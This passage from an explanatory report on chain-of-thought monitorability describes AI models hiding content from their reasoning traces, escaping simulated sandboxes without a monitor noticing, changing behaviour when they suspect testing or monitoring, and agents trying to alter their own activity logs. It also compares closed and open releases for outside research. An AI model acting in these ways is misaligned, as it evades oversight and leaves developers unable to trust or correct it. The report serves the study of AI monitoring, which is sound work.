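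Recent models were also better at leaving content out of their reasoning traces when explicitly told to, although they struggled to do so throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. UK AISI gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

In another test, UK AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes, which fits the idea that difficult misbehaviour is harder to hide.

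Models also react to being watched. In 96% of runs in one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them about a monitor. A test may therefore overstate how safely a model behaves when nothing suggests it is being watched.

OpenAI's own tests also show that monitorability has fallen. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's statement that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. But the traces are still useful. 凤凰网科技 reports that when Astra agents tried to alter their own activity logs, their reasoning showed what they were doing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI treats monitoring as essential because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

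### What outsiders can study

The kind of release determines which of these experiments an outsider can run:

| | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | Usually summaries | Complete | Complete |
| Internal activity | Developer and chosen partners | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware |
| Versions saved during training | Kept by the developer | Seldom published | Published |
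| Behaviour in everyday use | Developer can monitor it | Only whoever runs the model | Only whoever runs the model |

Developers of closed models hide exact reasoning traces partly to prevent distillation, so an outside researcher usually cannot tell whether a summary left out something important. With an open-weight model, the researcher can read the whole trace, or train the model to misbehave and test whether a monitor detects it. To find out when a behaviour began, the researcher also needs versions saved during training. Olmo 3 has these versions, which is why OpenAI could use it for an experiment on controllability and a course participant could use it to test for reward-seeking.

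Closed developers have evidence that open releases can't provide. OpenAI could compare early and late versions of o3 from a run far larger than any fully open one. It could also rerun part of GPT-5.4 Instant's training to check whether the grading error affected monitorability. OpenAI also sees incidents across a huge number of real tasks, whereas nobody collects the traces from every private copy of R1.

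Outsiders then have to trust the developer's account. Redwood Research could not work out whether the accidental pressure on GPT-5.4's traces was enough to matter, because OpenAI treats the amount of reinforcement learning it uses as a commercial secret. The reviewer found OpenAI's evidence reasonable but said it would not convince anyone who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

Shared tests help a little. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability tests and code for the main measure. This measure multiplies the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour that it passes. A monitor that catches 80% and passes 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Researchers can now use the same tests on Kimi or DeepSeek models.

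Results from open models may not apply to closed ones, because many open models learned to reason from another developer's traces. If such a model's trace is unfaithful, the cause could be its teacher, its own training or a mismatch between the two. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models are a cleaner test, but their base model's training data also included reasoning traces.

Some findings from closed models probably apply to open-weight ones. Unwritten reasoning improves with the base model, so it should also improve in open-weight models as their base models catch up. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence of this relationship and asks all frontier laboratories to publish their own figures. Open developers, including the K2-Horizon team, also commonly train on model-written data, which can increase controllability.

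GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times before writing the next one and so can do more work between words. If looping accounts for much of its unwritten reasoning, an open-weight model of equal ability but ordinary design might be easier to monitor. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports on the monitorability of two looped models called Ouro, each run at several depths on eight tasks. Neither accuracy nor trace length explained the changes in monitorability, so a trace can become more or less informative without changing length.
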